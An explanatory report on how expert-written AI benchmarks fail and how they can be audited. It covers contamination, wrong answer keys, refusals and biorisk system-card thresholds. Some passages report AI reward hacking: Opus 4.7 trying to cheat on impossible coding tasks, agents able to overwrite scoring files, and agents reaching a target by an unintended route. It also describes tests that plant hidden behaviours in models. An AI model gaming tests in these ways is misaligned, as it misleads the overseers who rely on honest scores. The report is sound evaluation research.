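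She may also ask a chatbot to improve the wording of her drafts. Depending on the provider's terms, that conversation can become training data for a later model, and it will include her answer key if she asks whether the key is right. Running the test sends every question to the company that hosts the model, and using that company's LLM as the grader sends the keys too. If the hospital then publishes the test with its answers, other people will copy it, and their copies will stay online after the hospital takes the original down.

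Crowdworkers can cause a related problem by having an LLM write their items. These items may not be in any training data, but they favour models similar to the one that wrote them. If an LLM writes 60 of a test's 200 items and gets 10% of their answer keys wrong, the test has six wrong keys. A chatbot built on the same LLM may repeat some of those mistakes and be marked correct, while a better chatbot loses six marks. A commissioner can ask for a source for every key, such as a page in a drug reference, and have a pharmacist check a sample.

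### Answers found during the test

A chatbot with web search can find a benchmark's answers online while it is being tested. This is called search-time contamination, a term that *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) credits to a 2025 paper by Han and colleagues. The 2026 paper measured the effect on agents that search the web and write up what they find. Every benchmark it examined had some contamination. The worst was MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, where answers to nearly a quarter of the questions could be retrieved from the web.

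That figure doesn't mean that a quarter of an agent's marks are undeserved, because an agent may know the answer anyway. For a hospital, searching is also part of the product. A chatbot that looks up the official leaflet for simvastatin and finds the warning about clarithromycin has done what a careful pharmacist would do. But if it finds the hospital's own answer key, its score doesn't show how it will handle the next patient.

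The two cases produce the same answer, so the tester has to read the log of searches and visited pages to tell them apart. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* recommends keeping such logs, running agents in an environment that blocks access to the test's files, and using private or newly generated questions.

### A contamination test on medical questions

Finding out what a model saw in training is harder, because developers seldom disclose their data. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tried two indirect methods in November 2026. They tested 12 models on 3,076 questions from four public medical benchmarks, including MedMCQA and a set from the US medical licensing exam.

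In the first method, a model saw only the answer options and tried to reconstruct the question. An LLM judge then decided whether the result matched the original. The two best models succeeded on about 26% of the questions and the weakest on 9%. Models also answered more accurately on questions they could reconstruct (88.4%) than on those they could not (81.0%). When the researchers hid the options and asked for a free-text answer, the gap grew to 14.5 percentage points.

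Nananukul and Kejriwal found better support for another explanation of this apparent memorisation: a question about a well-known disease is easier both to answer and to guess from its options. Two AI raters examined 120 of the successful reconstructions and agreed that 107 could be inferred from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge. Neither found one that contained a distinctive detail of the original. When the researchers compared different models on the same question, the link between reconstructing it and answering it correctly disappeared.

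The second method tested memory for exact wording. Each model received the first half of a question and had to complete it. In one version the instructions named the benchmark, and in the other they described the text only as a medical exam question. A model that had memorised the benchmark should do better when told its name. Overlap with the true text was almost the same in both versions, at 22.4 and 22.3 out of 100. Near-verbatim completions were rare, at 10 and 4 out of 2,160.

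These results are good evidence against word-for-word memorisation of most of the questions. They can't rule out a weaker form, in which a model learned the right answer from a discussion of the question in its training data.

The same study used Claude Opus 5.5 to audit the answer keys. The model judged 612 questions: 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, 107 that all 12 models missed, and 60 drawn at random from those that all 12 solved. A second AI reviewer then tried to defend each flagged key, after which 125 flags remained. Only 25 of these concerned a wrong or outdated key. The other 100 questions were ambiguous or had an equally defensible alternative answer.

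Removing the 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points and left the ranking almost unchanged. Two models tied at 86.83% ended up 0.3 points apart. As on HLE-Physics, the rise is mostly arithmetic, because no model had solved 65 of the deleted questions. Deleting those alone raises a score of 86.8% to 88.7%. The stable ranking is more informative because it suggests that the defective questions did not put one model ahead of another.

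No clinician checked the flags. If they are all correct, at least 4% of the questions were defective. The true share could be higher because the auditor did not review the roughly 1,080 questions outside its three groups. It found nothing wrong in the 60 that every model had solved, but 0 in 60 is compatible with a defect rate of up to about 5% in that group.

### Private sets, canary strings and twin items

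The pharmacist can take precautions that are simpler than reconstructing hidden questions. Each of them catches some kinds of contamination and misses others.

| Precaution | What it can do | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Private set: the hospital never publishes the items or keys | Keeps them off the web | Questions copied from an exam that was already public, and items that a provider stores when the hospital runs the test |
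| Canary string: a long random code, found nowhere else, in every file of the test | Lets developers filter the files out of training data. A model that can reproduce the code has almost certainly seen a file containing it | Copies without the code, and models that saw the files but can't recall the code |
| Twin items: newly written questions of the same kind and difficulty | Show whether the score drops when the exact questions are unfamiliar | Small effects, and differences in difficulty between the two sets |

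A canary string is therefore informative only when a model reproduces it. If a student copies one question into a forum post without the string, a model trained on that post will learn the question but not the string.

Twin items give the most direct estimate of how much contamination inflates a score. For the patient taking simvastatin with clarithromycin, the twin could be a patient on simvastatin who has just received itraconazole for a fungal infection, a combination that is dangerous for the same reason. A second twin could keep the original drugs and change everything else in the message. If the chatbot fails only the itraconazole version, it may have learned one pair of drugs without the underlying pharmacology. If it fails the reworded version, it probably depended on the original wording.

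The comparison needs many items. Suppose the chatbot gets 176 of 200 original items right (88%) and 160 of 200 twins (80%). If all the answers are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the eight-point drop runs from about 1 to 15 points. With 50 items in each set and the same percentages, it runs from a 6-point rise to a 22-point drop, which is too wide to show whether accuracy fell. Analysing each original and its twin as a pair can narrow the interval.

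A clear drop could also mean that the new items are harder. The pharmacist can check this by giving both sets to a few colleagues who have seen neither. She could also test an older model whose training ended before the originals went online. If that model also scores lower on the new items, they are probably harder.

### What a few prompts in a chat window miss

Specialists often form a first opinion of a model by typing a few hard questions into its chat app. They may wrongly conclude from poor answers that the model doesn't know the subject, when the test may have used a low-effort setting, no tools, one attempt at each question and, in some fields, a different model from the one named at the top of the screen.

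That last problem affects biologists in particular. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, Claude Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and Claude Mythos, which gives approved organisations more access. According to Anthropic's June 2026 system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model), when Fable 5's safety filters blocked a request in the chat app, the app passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user. On a virology test in that report, Opus 4.8 scored 47% and Mythos 5 scored 56%. A virologist who missed the notice could therefore have underestimated Fable 5 by several points.

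In August, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had cut these blocks by about 85%. The remaining blocks covered dual-use research (research that could also help make a weapon) in fields such as virology and toxicology.

Refusals can also hide what a model knows. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and compared it with earlier models, including Claude Opus 4, which refused more than 90% of a test on dangerous human pathogens but scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions it did answer. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 questions and gets seven of the other ten right. Its score is 7% if refusals count as failures and 70% if the tester leaves them out. The first figure describes what a user would get through the normal interface. The second may exaggerate what the model knows, because the ten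 questions it answered could be the easiest. A report should give both figures and the refusal rate.

A response that refuses a task can also contain much of the answer, which a grader who reads only the refusal will miss. GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task and offered a safer alternative, but its description of the alternative included much of what the original task had asked for.

Even without refusals, a model's settings can change its score as much as a new version does. All Things How lists HLE scores for Claude Opus 4.7 at different effort levels, which control how much work the model does before it answers. The score rose from 43.0% at the lowest level to 55.4% at the second highest, then fell to 54.7% at the highest. In the medical study, reasoning before answering raised the score of one small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, by about three points.

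Instructions can change a model's behaviour more than its knowledge. On coding tasks with no honest solution, Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and 12.5% when its instructions discouraged cheating, according to All Things How. A tester who reports either figure needs to include the instructions.

Extra material can raise or lower a model's score, so a tester who tries only one setup can't know whether the material helped. Anthropic asked several models to predict which modified versions of a harmless virus shell would assemble correctly. Some earlier models did worse when given public sequences to learn from, because those sequences came from a different type of the virus. Mythos 5 did about as well with them as without them. In another task, designing RNA sequences, models improved on most measures when they had more time and could read reports of eight previous attempts.

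Repeated attempts matter most when the user can recognise a good answer. A model that solves a problem one time in five will succeed at least once in five independent tries about two-thirds of the time. The higher figure applies to a chemist who can check each result in the laboratory. A patient asking about simvastatin usually reads one reply and can't tell whether it is good, so the relevant figure for the hospital is the single-try rate.

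A specialist or an ML engineer may have only part of the knowledge needed to find good settings. Anthropic concludes from its own testing that getting the most out of a model in science takes substantial expertise in both the science and LLMs, and often several rounds of adjustment. It therefore pairs biologists with skilled LLM users in several of its exercises. In September, Anthropic reported that junior scientists who tested the next version, Mythos 5.1, found they needed their subject knowledge to phrase questions in a way that drew out useful information.

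### Comparisons with people

A score of 88% means more to a hospital if it knows how pharmacists would do on the same test. But published human scores often come from different questions, conditions or people.

The medical study compares its models with an "expert" score of 87% on the US licensing questions and 90% on MedMCQA. Both figures come from earlier work and have no margin of error. The best models scored 94.7% and 83.8%, so they appear to beat experts on the licensing questions and fall short of them on MedMCQA. But some questions in the public MedMCQA dataset have garbled answer options, so that comparison is fair only if the experts saw the same garbled text. To check their LLM judge, Nananukul and Kejriwal hired a licensed veterinarian, whom they elsewhere call a clinician. The veterinarian agreed with 49 of 50 verdicts, which is reassuring evidence that the judge can tell whether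 two answers match, but weaker evidence that it is right on fine points of human medicine.

Specialists may also answer only a few of the questions. SecureBio often assigns them a subset, and it reports that GPT-5.5 outscored every specialist on World Class Bio, a test of very rare knowledge, except one who had answered two questions. That person could score only 0%, 50% or 100% if each question counted as right or wrong. Whether a model is "better than every expert" depends on who took part, and the fewer questions each specialist answers, the more likely it is that one of them will outscore the model by chance.

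People and models also work with different time limits and tools. For the RNA task, the company Dyno Therapeutics has tested 57 people since 2018 and told them to spend no more than two or three hours. Mythos 5 made eight attempts, each limited to two hours of tool use. One of the eight produced a better design than any of the people had, but the model's average result did not beat the best person's. Whether this counts as beating the best human depends on whether users will make one attempt or eight.

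### The highest score that wrong keys allow

Wrong keys limit how high a score can go. Let *e* be the key error rate, *s* the share of sound items that a model solves, and *m* the share of defective items on which its answer happens to match the key. Then:

score = s(1 − e) + me

If the model never matches a wrong key, *m* is zero and the second term disappears. A perfect model has *s* = 1, so its score is 1 − *e*. HLE's organisers estimated that experts disagreed with about 18% of its biology, chemistry and health answers. If *e*, the key error rate, is also 18%, a perfect model would score about 82% on those questions.

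| Key error rate | Model that solves 90% of sound items | Model that solves 95% | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | 95.0% | 100% |
| 5% | 85.5% | 90.3% | 95% |
| 18% | 73.8% | 77.9% | 82% |
| 30% | 63.0% | 66.5% | 70% |

The model that scores 77.9% fails one sound question in 20, though a reader may take the score to mean that it fails more than one question in five. Wrong keys also narrow the gap between good models' scores. On a test of 200 items, the second model's lead over the first shrinks from ten items to about eight when 18% of the keys are wrong.

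Some models score above 1 − e. If a model scores 95% on a test with an estimated key error rate of 18%, it must have matched at least 72% of the defective keys, even if it solved every sound item:

m = (0.95 − 0.82) / 0.18 ≈ 0.72

A score above 1 − *e*, where *e* is the share of defective questions, may mean that the model memorised the keys, but a score only slightly above it is no cause for suspicion. The auditors may have overestimated *e*, perhaps by counting every question with two defensible answers as defective. A model will often pick the keyed answer to such a question without cheating. Guessing also raises scores on multiple-choice tests. With four options, a model that guesses on the defective questions matches a quarter of the keys, which raises the limit from 82% to 86.5%.

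The best way to check for contamination is to look at the model's answers to questions with wrong keys. The key to one HLE question was −√2, but the correct answer was 2 − √2. If a model answers −√2, and also matches other wrong keys that no textbook or sensible argument would produce, it has probably seen the answers. The pharmacist should therefore save any wrong keys she finds.

Even a test with a perfect answer key can have a ceiling effect, where scores near the maximum no longer separate good systems from better ones. In the medical study, all 12 models solved 1,448 of the 3,076 questions and all 12 missed another 107, so about half of the questions had no influence on the ranking. Nananukul and Kejriwal could not reliably separate the four leading models on any of the benchmarks.

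### The Virology Capabilities Test

Biology tests have become less informative in a different way. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 specialist-written questions about practical laboratory work, many with images, on subjects that are hard to learn from a web search. A comparison group of specialists averaged 22.1%.

OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of them in early 2025. According to SecureBio, which helped develop the test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and then GPT-5.5 had outscored them all by April 2026. *Biological weapons development*, from the tracking site TakeOverBench, lists an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, at 48%.

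| Who took the test | Reported by | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | Anthropic | 22.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TakeOverBench | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 50% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release | SecureBio | 52.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 57% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 56% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 58% |

The comparison with specialists is saturated, although the test itself is not, since these scores are far below 100%. Anthropic calls a VCT result notable if a model reaches 22.1%, and every model in the table scores at least twice that, so another pass would add no new information.

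Differences among the recent scores are also too small to mean much. When Anthropic updated its software for running the test, Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59% and Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55%, reversing their order even though neither model had changed.

The strict marking makes the specialists' 22.1% look worse than it is. To get a question right, the test-taker has to select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Suppose each question has six statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 78% of the time. If her mistakes are independent, she gets the whole question right only 23% of the time:

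0.78⁶ ≈ 0.23

On the same assumptions, a model that scores 58% judges about 91% of the statements correctly. Its lead over the experts, 91% to 78%, is impressive but much smaller than "more than twice the experts' score" suggests.

Labeling errors compound in the same way. If 2% of the statements have the wrong label, about 11% of six-statement questions have a wrong answer key. Wrong keys alone could hold every model at 59% only if 41% of the questions were defective. That rate would be high, but physicists found a higher one in CMT-Benchmark. Without an audit of the VCT's keys, nobody can tell how much of the missing 41% is due to models still getting the virology wrong.

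Newer tests have not restored people's lead over models. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% on World Class Bio, which has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of experts have. It scored 64.7% on the pathogen test and 56.2% on a molecular biology test, and beat every specialist on both.

### What system cards use instead

Anthropic's decisions about biology depend on two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new one.

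Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 listed several knowledge tests, including questions about bioweapons and a general laboratory benchmark called LAB-Bench. By September 2026, Anthropic had left those two out of its biology assessment and kept three older automated tests for CB-1, including the VCT. It plans to drop one of the three, which asks models to design DNA fragments that get past screening by companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic is concerned that the scores are a poor measure of whether a design would work, because the grader can reject valid designs and accept useless ones. This flaw undermines the test's validity whether models score high or low.

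For CB-2, Anthropic relies on unpublished sequence problems like the RNA task and, above all, on exercises with people. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, also notes this dependence on human-run evaluations. In one exercise, biologists worked with LLM experts for 16 hours on a plan to protect crops from an imaginary engineered fungus. With Mythos 5, two of the three teams of general biologists outscored all three teams that included plant-disease specialists. Anthropic considered this its strongest single sign of CB-2 ability. With Mythos 5.1, the specialist teams scored slightly higher.

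These exercises come closer to real use than a question-and-answer test does, but six teams in the first round and five in the second are too few to show whether the difference between the models was real. No team in either exercise worked without the model, so most of the evidence that it helped comes from participants' and graders' estimates. The grading was also uneven. Two chemists rated the help from Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while a third gave it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4.

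Anthropic decided in June that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 but near the threshold. It reached the same verdict, with less hesitation, on Mythos 5.1, and again in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. It based each decision mainly on reviewers' observations that the models rarely produced new ideas, judged plans poorly and made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

In November 2026 the company released Mythos 5.2 and again judged that it had not crossed the higher threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees, and his *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes results from the new exercises. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

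Mowshowitz doubts, however, that this method would warn of a sudden jump in ability. Each model does slightly better than the last, and Anthropic then decides whether the total is enough to cross the threshold. He asks what higher number would have crossed it. He also expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' current weaknesses.

Anthropic's findings support that last concern. In June it expected that better prompting and software could fix some of the faults its reviewers had found, such as inventing citations and losing track of requirements in long sessions. If so, a model that falls short in a 16-hour exercise could become more dangerous months after release without any new training. Weak ideas and poor strategic judgement are probably harder to fix this way, and Anthropic gives them more weight. Its November decision can therefore be right even if Mowshowitz's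 doubt is justified.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes adding levels between the two thresholds, based on whether a model removes particular bottlenecks. Developers could then see that a model was approaching the higher threshold before it crossed it. The proposal works only if developers set the levels before seeing the results.

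## Supports that make a specialist's evaluation usable

Specialists' tests have many faults, but ML engineers' benchmarks fail too, often in the test environment or the scoring code. Leaving the whole job to engineers therefore would not guarantee a commissioner a sound test. Both kinds of author need checks for the mistakes they are likely to overlook.

### Faults in benchmarks that engineers build

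The clearest evidence of engineers' mistakes comes from tests of AI agents. These benchmarks give an agent something to act on, such as a copy of a website or a folder of code, and use a program to check the result. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) audited ten popular ones, chosen from those that leading AI companies use or that had won awards at academic conferences.

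The Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers task validity, outcome validity, and reporting. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the skill being tested. Outcome validity means that the scoring program passes an agent if and only if it has completed the task. Of the ten benchmarks assessed with the checklist, seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

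| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline customer service | In 38% of tasks the request is impossible, so an agent that does nothing passes | A do-nothing agent scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer, paid programming jobs | Agents can overwrite the files that test their work | 100% is possible without doing any of the jobs |
| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | The checker varies the numbers in its inputs but not their shape or layout in memory | About 31 points too high |
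| OSWorld, using a computer | Live websites changed after release and broke 13 of the 46 browser tasks | 28 points too low for one agent on those tasks |

The do-nothing agent on τ-bench beat a real agent built on GPT-4o, which solved 35% of the airline tasks. Zhu and colleagues picked well-known benchmarks and judged them against their own checklist, so the seven-in-ten figure isn't a failure rate for agent tests in general. The evidence for the individual faults is solid, though, because anyone with the code can run an agent that does nothing and check the result.

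Faults can also survive careful human review. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that reviewers selected to exclude unreliable ones. OpenAI later re-examined 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found material faults in 82 of them (59.4%), which is 16% of the whole set. The audit did not cover the other 362 tasks.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but has since withdrawn that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and five software engineers reviewed each flagged task. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken (34% of the 731), while AI agents working with a researcher found 200 (27%). Some tests rejected working solutions for lacking a detail that the instructions never mentioned, which is the same mistake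 as the pharmacist's demand for muscle damage.

The best models pass 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimates, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%, so the best models must pass at least a third of the broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete solution passes, so broken tasks can raise a score as well as lower it.

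Experience with AI agents should help an engineer keep the test files out of an agent's reach, or think to check the evaluation with an agent that does nothing. It helps less with mistakes about the subject being tested. For example, CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in websites. In one type of attack, the attacker makes a database pause and learns from the delay. The scoring program checked the database's log for the pause command, but the command can appear there without running. This mistake inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points, and someone who knew databases well was more likely to notice it than someone who only knew ML.

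### Training, templates and shared formats

Specialists can learn the rules of question writing before writing any questions. The evidence that this works is indirect. Exam writers usually know such rules, and in the *BenchMarker* audit, exam questions broke far fewer of them than crowdworkers' questions did. The tool's instructions would also make good training material, since they give a definition, three flawed questions and three sound ones for each of its 19 rules. Two researchers who used the definitions and examples to label questions agreed more than 80% of the time.

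The people who check the questions also need some training. *BenchMarker* avoided using crowdworkers because, in a study it cites, they disagreed with experts about question quality 25% of the time.

A template can help experts record facts that seem too obvious to write down. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, suggest that authors become fixed on their own solution and assume everyone would make the same choices. The pharmacist's template could have separate fields for the patient's other medicines, the points a reply must contain, and the source for each point, since an empty field is easier to notice than an omission in prose.

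The finished items then need a format that other people can run. Inspect, free software from the UK's AI Security Institute, sends items to a model, handles errors and records the results, but it can't check whether an answer key is right. The pharmacist can fill in a spreadsheet and leave an engineer to load it. NAAIMES recommends such software because it reduces one-off programming mistakes and lets others repeat the test, but gives no figures for the reduction.

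An evaluation's records matter as much as its score, because they let the hospital regrade old replies after it corrects an answer key, without running the chatbot again. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators keep every input and output, including those of an LLM grader, along with the model version, host and settings.

### A second specialist who answers the items

A second specialist should answer each item before seeing the answer key, as in GPQA, because reading an item is a weaker check than answering it. ScienceAgentBench's creators and nine subject specialists reviewed its 102 scientific data analysis tasks in several rounds. Tu and colleagues then gave LLMs each task's instructions, reference solution, scoring program and technical set-up, and asked them to look for contradictions. The benchmark's creators confirmed 12 defects.

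In one task, the instructions named a file of heart recordings labelled 1,000 hertz, but the reference solution used one labelled 100 hertz. Another task asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a text notation for molecules, while the scoring program searched for their ordinary names. Both instructions look reasonable on their own, but a specialist who followed them exactly and submitted her answer would have had a good chance of discovering that something was wrong.

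The LLM check costs little enough to run before the second specialist starts. On 50 bioinformatics tasks, independent experts had identified 24 problems. Five LLMs together found 20 of these (83.3%) for less than $15. They also reported other problems, but the study did not establish how many were real, so the specialist should expect some false alarms.

### An engineer's pilot run

Before the main run, an engineer should try to get a good score without doing the task. For the pharmacist's test, the engineer could write four fake chatbots.

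| Fake chatbot | Expected score | What a different score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Returns nothing | 0% | The grader treats silence as a correct reply |
| Copies the answer key | 100% | The grader rejects correct answers |
| Lists every possible answer | 0% | The grader looks for the right words and ignores the rest |
| Tells every patient to avoid the combination | The share of items where that is correct | Something is wrong in the key or the grader |

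The last of these also shows how much credit the test gives for always being cautious. τ-bench also had the fault in the third row, because an agent could inflate its score by 40 points by listing every possible answer.

Zhu and colleagues recommend running a solver that submits known correct solutions and examining odd results in the pilot. If a model fails the easy items, those items may be impossible. If it passes only the difficult ones, there may be a shortcut. During trial runs of CVE-Bench, agents kept succeeding at one type of attack, and the developers found that the agents could reach the target server by a route that should have been closed. Closing it lowered the agents' success rates by 10%.

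NAAIMES advises evaluators to alternate small test runs with larger ones until the set-up works. It also suggests comparing early scores with published ones, because a hosting service may run a degraded version of a model. The pharmacist would probably attribute a poor score to the model's weak knowledge of pharmacology, while an engineer would check the hosting service first.

### Flagging suspect items from response patterns

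If many models have taken a test, their answers can show which items are worth rereading. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) adapted a method from educational testing to find these items.

They start from the assumption behind any ranking by total score, which is that the total tells us everything the test can about a model's ability. A single ability, *θ*, then determines how likely a model is to get each item right. For an item of difficulty *z*:

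P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

The Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing, implies that a better AI model is more likely to answer each item correctly. Models that get one sound item right should therefore do better on any other sound item than models that get it wrong.

Suppose 60 models take the pharmacist's test, and 40 of them get an ordinary item right. The table compares that item with two others.

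| | Ordinary item right | Ordinary item wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sound item: marked right | 30 | 8 |
| Sound item: marked wrong | 10 | 12 |
| Item with a wrong key: marked right | 6 | 12 |
| Item with a wrong key: marked wrong | 34 | 8 |

The correlation is positive if the number of models that got both items right, multiplied by the number that got both wrong, is larger than the product of the other two numbers. It is negative if the first product is smaller. For the sound item, 30 × 12 = 360 is larger than 8 × 10 = 80, so the correlation is positive. For the item with the wrong key, 6 × 8 = 48 is smaller than 12 × 34 = 408, so the correlation is negative, because the better models give the correct answer and are marked wrong, while some weaker ones choose the keyed answer by mistake.

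The full procedure has five steps:

1. Collect the right and wrong answers of many models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.
2. For every pair of items, calculate the tetrachoric correlation. This treats each right or wrong answer as the visible sign of an underlying strength that did or didn't reach a threshold, and estimates how closely the two strengths are related.
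3. Average each item's correlations with all the others.
4. Rank the items from the lowest average to the highest. A sound item should have a positive average.
5. Have experts review the items with the lowest averages.

Truong and colleagues applied this method to nine benchmarks, with 50 flagged items from each. Two licensed medical professionals reviewed the three medical benchmarks, and a native speaker reviewed the Thai one. Reviewers confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 flagged items (84%) on the benchmark where the method worked best, but the typical share may be much lower.

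The method can still save a lot of reading. An earlier revision of the GSM8K mathematics benchmark had found 88 invalid questions among 997, so a random sample of 50 would contain about four. Guided by the flags, the reviewer also found 16 invalid questions that the earlier revision had missed.

Some faults had little to do with the subject. In one Thai question, scanning software apparently misread the numeral for seven as three, which removed the correct option. In a GSM8K question, the grading program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". A separate check of the first 100 GSM8K questions found about 30 that were invalid, roughly 28 of them because of grading faults.

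The 84% applies only to the flagged items, so it doesn't show how many faults remain among the others. The method can't calculate a correlation for an item that every model answers the same way, so it can't find a wrong answer key that every model matches. It can also flag a sound item that tests a different skill, such as a question on pharmacy law in a test of drug interactions. Deleting every flagged item without reading it would therefore narrow the test.

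In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) developed a later version with 114 models. They fit two curves to each item, one that assumes a very strong model would always match the key and one that assumes it never would. An item is suspect if the second curve fits better. GPT-5.4 combined other models' judgements and marked 95% of the 200 most suspect items as having wrong keys. That figure therefore measures agreement among models, and experts might have given a different one.

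Ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the key is much simpler and did almost as well in the same comparison, with 91.5% in the top 200. A pharmacist can do this without statistics by rereading each item where most of ten strong models disagree with her answer. Sending private items to ten outside companies risks contamination, so she should prefer models that the hospital can download and run itself.

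### Repairs and version numbers

A specialist who hasn't seen a test item should review it after its wording or answer key changes, because corrections can introduce new errors, as they did in attempts to improve MMLU and TruthfulQA.

Corrections also need to reach everyone who has copied the test. Land and Bikel found errors from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro in later benchmarks that had reused their questions, sometimes in many variants. They also found that known wrong answers can help reveal problems in a model's training. One model that scores other models' replies agreed with 78% of the wrong answers, compared with 38% for similar models. This suggests that it had learned from the faulty data or that its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

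NAAIMES recommends version numbers with three parts, such as 1.0.0. The first part changes after a major redesign, the second after additions or adjustments, and the third after a bug fix. Even a seemingly small fix, such as a corrected answer key, can change a ranking. After GSM8K was revised, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place. The hospital should therefore compare two chatbots only on the same version of the test.

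Some answer keys go out of date. Website changes made some OSWorld tasks unusable, and a medical answer key can become wrong when prescribing advice changes. If the specialist records a source and a date for each key, whoever maintains the evaluation later will know which ones to recheck.

### Tools that draft items from a description

A specialist can also describe a behaviour and have an LLM write the test. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues had language models write large sets of test questions, which crowdworkers then checked. Newer tools produce whole conversations.

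Anthropic's tool Petri starts from a description in ordinary language. One LLM plays the user and simulates the surroundings, while others score the conversations and pick out the most worrying for people to read. Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 descriptions in a pilot, and has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and changes that make the conversations look less like tests.

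Petri is for discovering problems, while its companion Bloom estimates how often a known problem occurs. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages. Suppose the pharmacist worries that the chatbot reassures patients who mention two drugs that are dangerous together. An LLM first works out what this behaviour would look like, then drafts scenarios and plays the patient in each one. Finally, a judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

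Gupta and colleagues compared the judges' scores with human scores on 40 transcripts. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a correlation of 0.86, and the next best had 0.75. With so few transcripts, the true correlation for Opus 4.1 could be anywhere from about 0.74 to 0.93. The developers had also refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably raised both correlations.

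A high correlation doesn't guarantee an accurate failure rate. A judge that scored every transcript two points higher than people did would correlate perfectly with them, but every 5 would become a 7 and count as a failure. Opus 4.1 agreed best with people at the two ends of the scale, which is reassuring for a threshold of 7, though the pharmacist should check this on her own transcripts.

In another test, Gupta and colleagues gave models secret instructions to show one of ten odd habits. Bloom distinguished the instructed models from the same models without the instructions for nine of the ten habits. The exception was self-promotion, which the model showed about as much without the instructions.

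The choice of LLM affects what the tool measures. When Gupta and colleagues asked for 100 political scenarios, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant than any other model. The LLM that plays the user also affects the scores. For one habit, the scores of instructed and uninstructed models differed by about six points with most LLMs in that role but by only one point with GPT-5.

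A failure rate from Bloom describes conversations that particular LLMs invented. If the drafting model always writes patients who list their medicines clearly, the pharmacist won't learn how the tested model responds to those who don't. She can draft scenarios with two or more models, compare them with real messages and reject the implausible ones. The published checks compared the judges' scores with the developers' own labels, so a specialist still has to verify the medical facts in every scenario.

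### An invented case: a toxicologist's 200 drafts

The numbers in this case are invented. A poisons information centre wants to know whether a chatbot gives worried parents the right first advice. A toxicologist drafts 200 messages, such as one from the father of a toddler who has bitten into a dishwasher tablet. She gives each one an answer key naming one of three actions: call an ambulance, go to hospital, or stay at home and watch the child. Unknown to her, 24 of the messages have a wrong key or no single defensible answer.

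| After this step | Items left | Faulty items left | Key error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First drafts | 200 | 24 | 12% |
| Question-writing check | 192 | 18 | 9.4% |
| Second toxicologist answers every item | 182 | 5 | 2.7% |
| Engineer's pilot run | 178 | 5 | 2.8% |
| Review of statistically flagged items | 177 | 2 | 1.1% |
| 27 items set aside for adjusting the grader | 150 | 2 | 1.3% |

A colleague trained in question writing checks the drafts against a template that requires the child's age, the product, the amount and the time since the accident. Eight drafts cannot be fixed, and she rewrites others that lack a fact or hint at the answer. Her review removes six of the 24 faults.

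The second toxicologist's answers match 165 of the 192 keys, or 86%. The two toxicologists look up the other 27 items in reference works, then correct nine keys, keep eight, and drop ten items they can't settle. This check removes 13 faults, but five remain because both toxicologists made the same mistake. It also removes six sound items that were among the hardest, so the test is now a little easier than the job.

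The engineer finds that the LLM grader treats an empty reply as "stay at home" and marks it as a pass on 40% of the items. She corrects the grader's instructions and drops four items that nearly duplicate others. This step doesn't improve any answer key, but without it a chatbot that crashed could have scored 40%.

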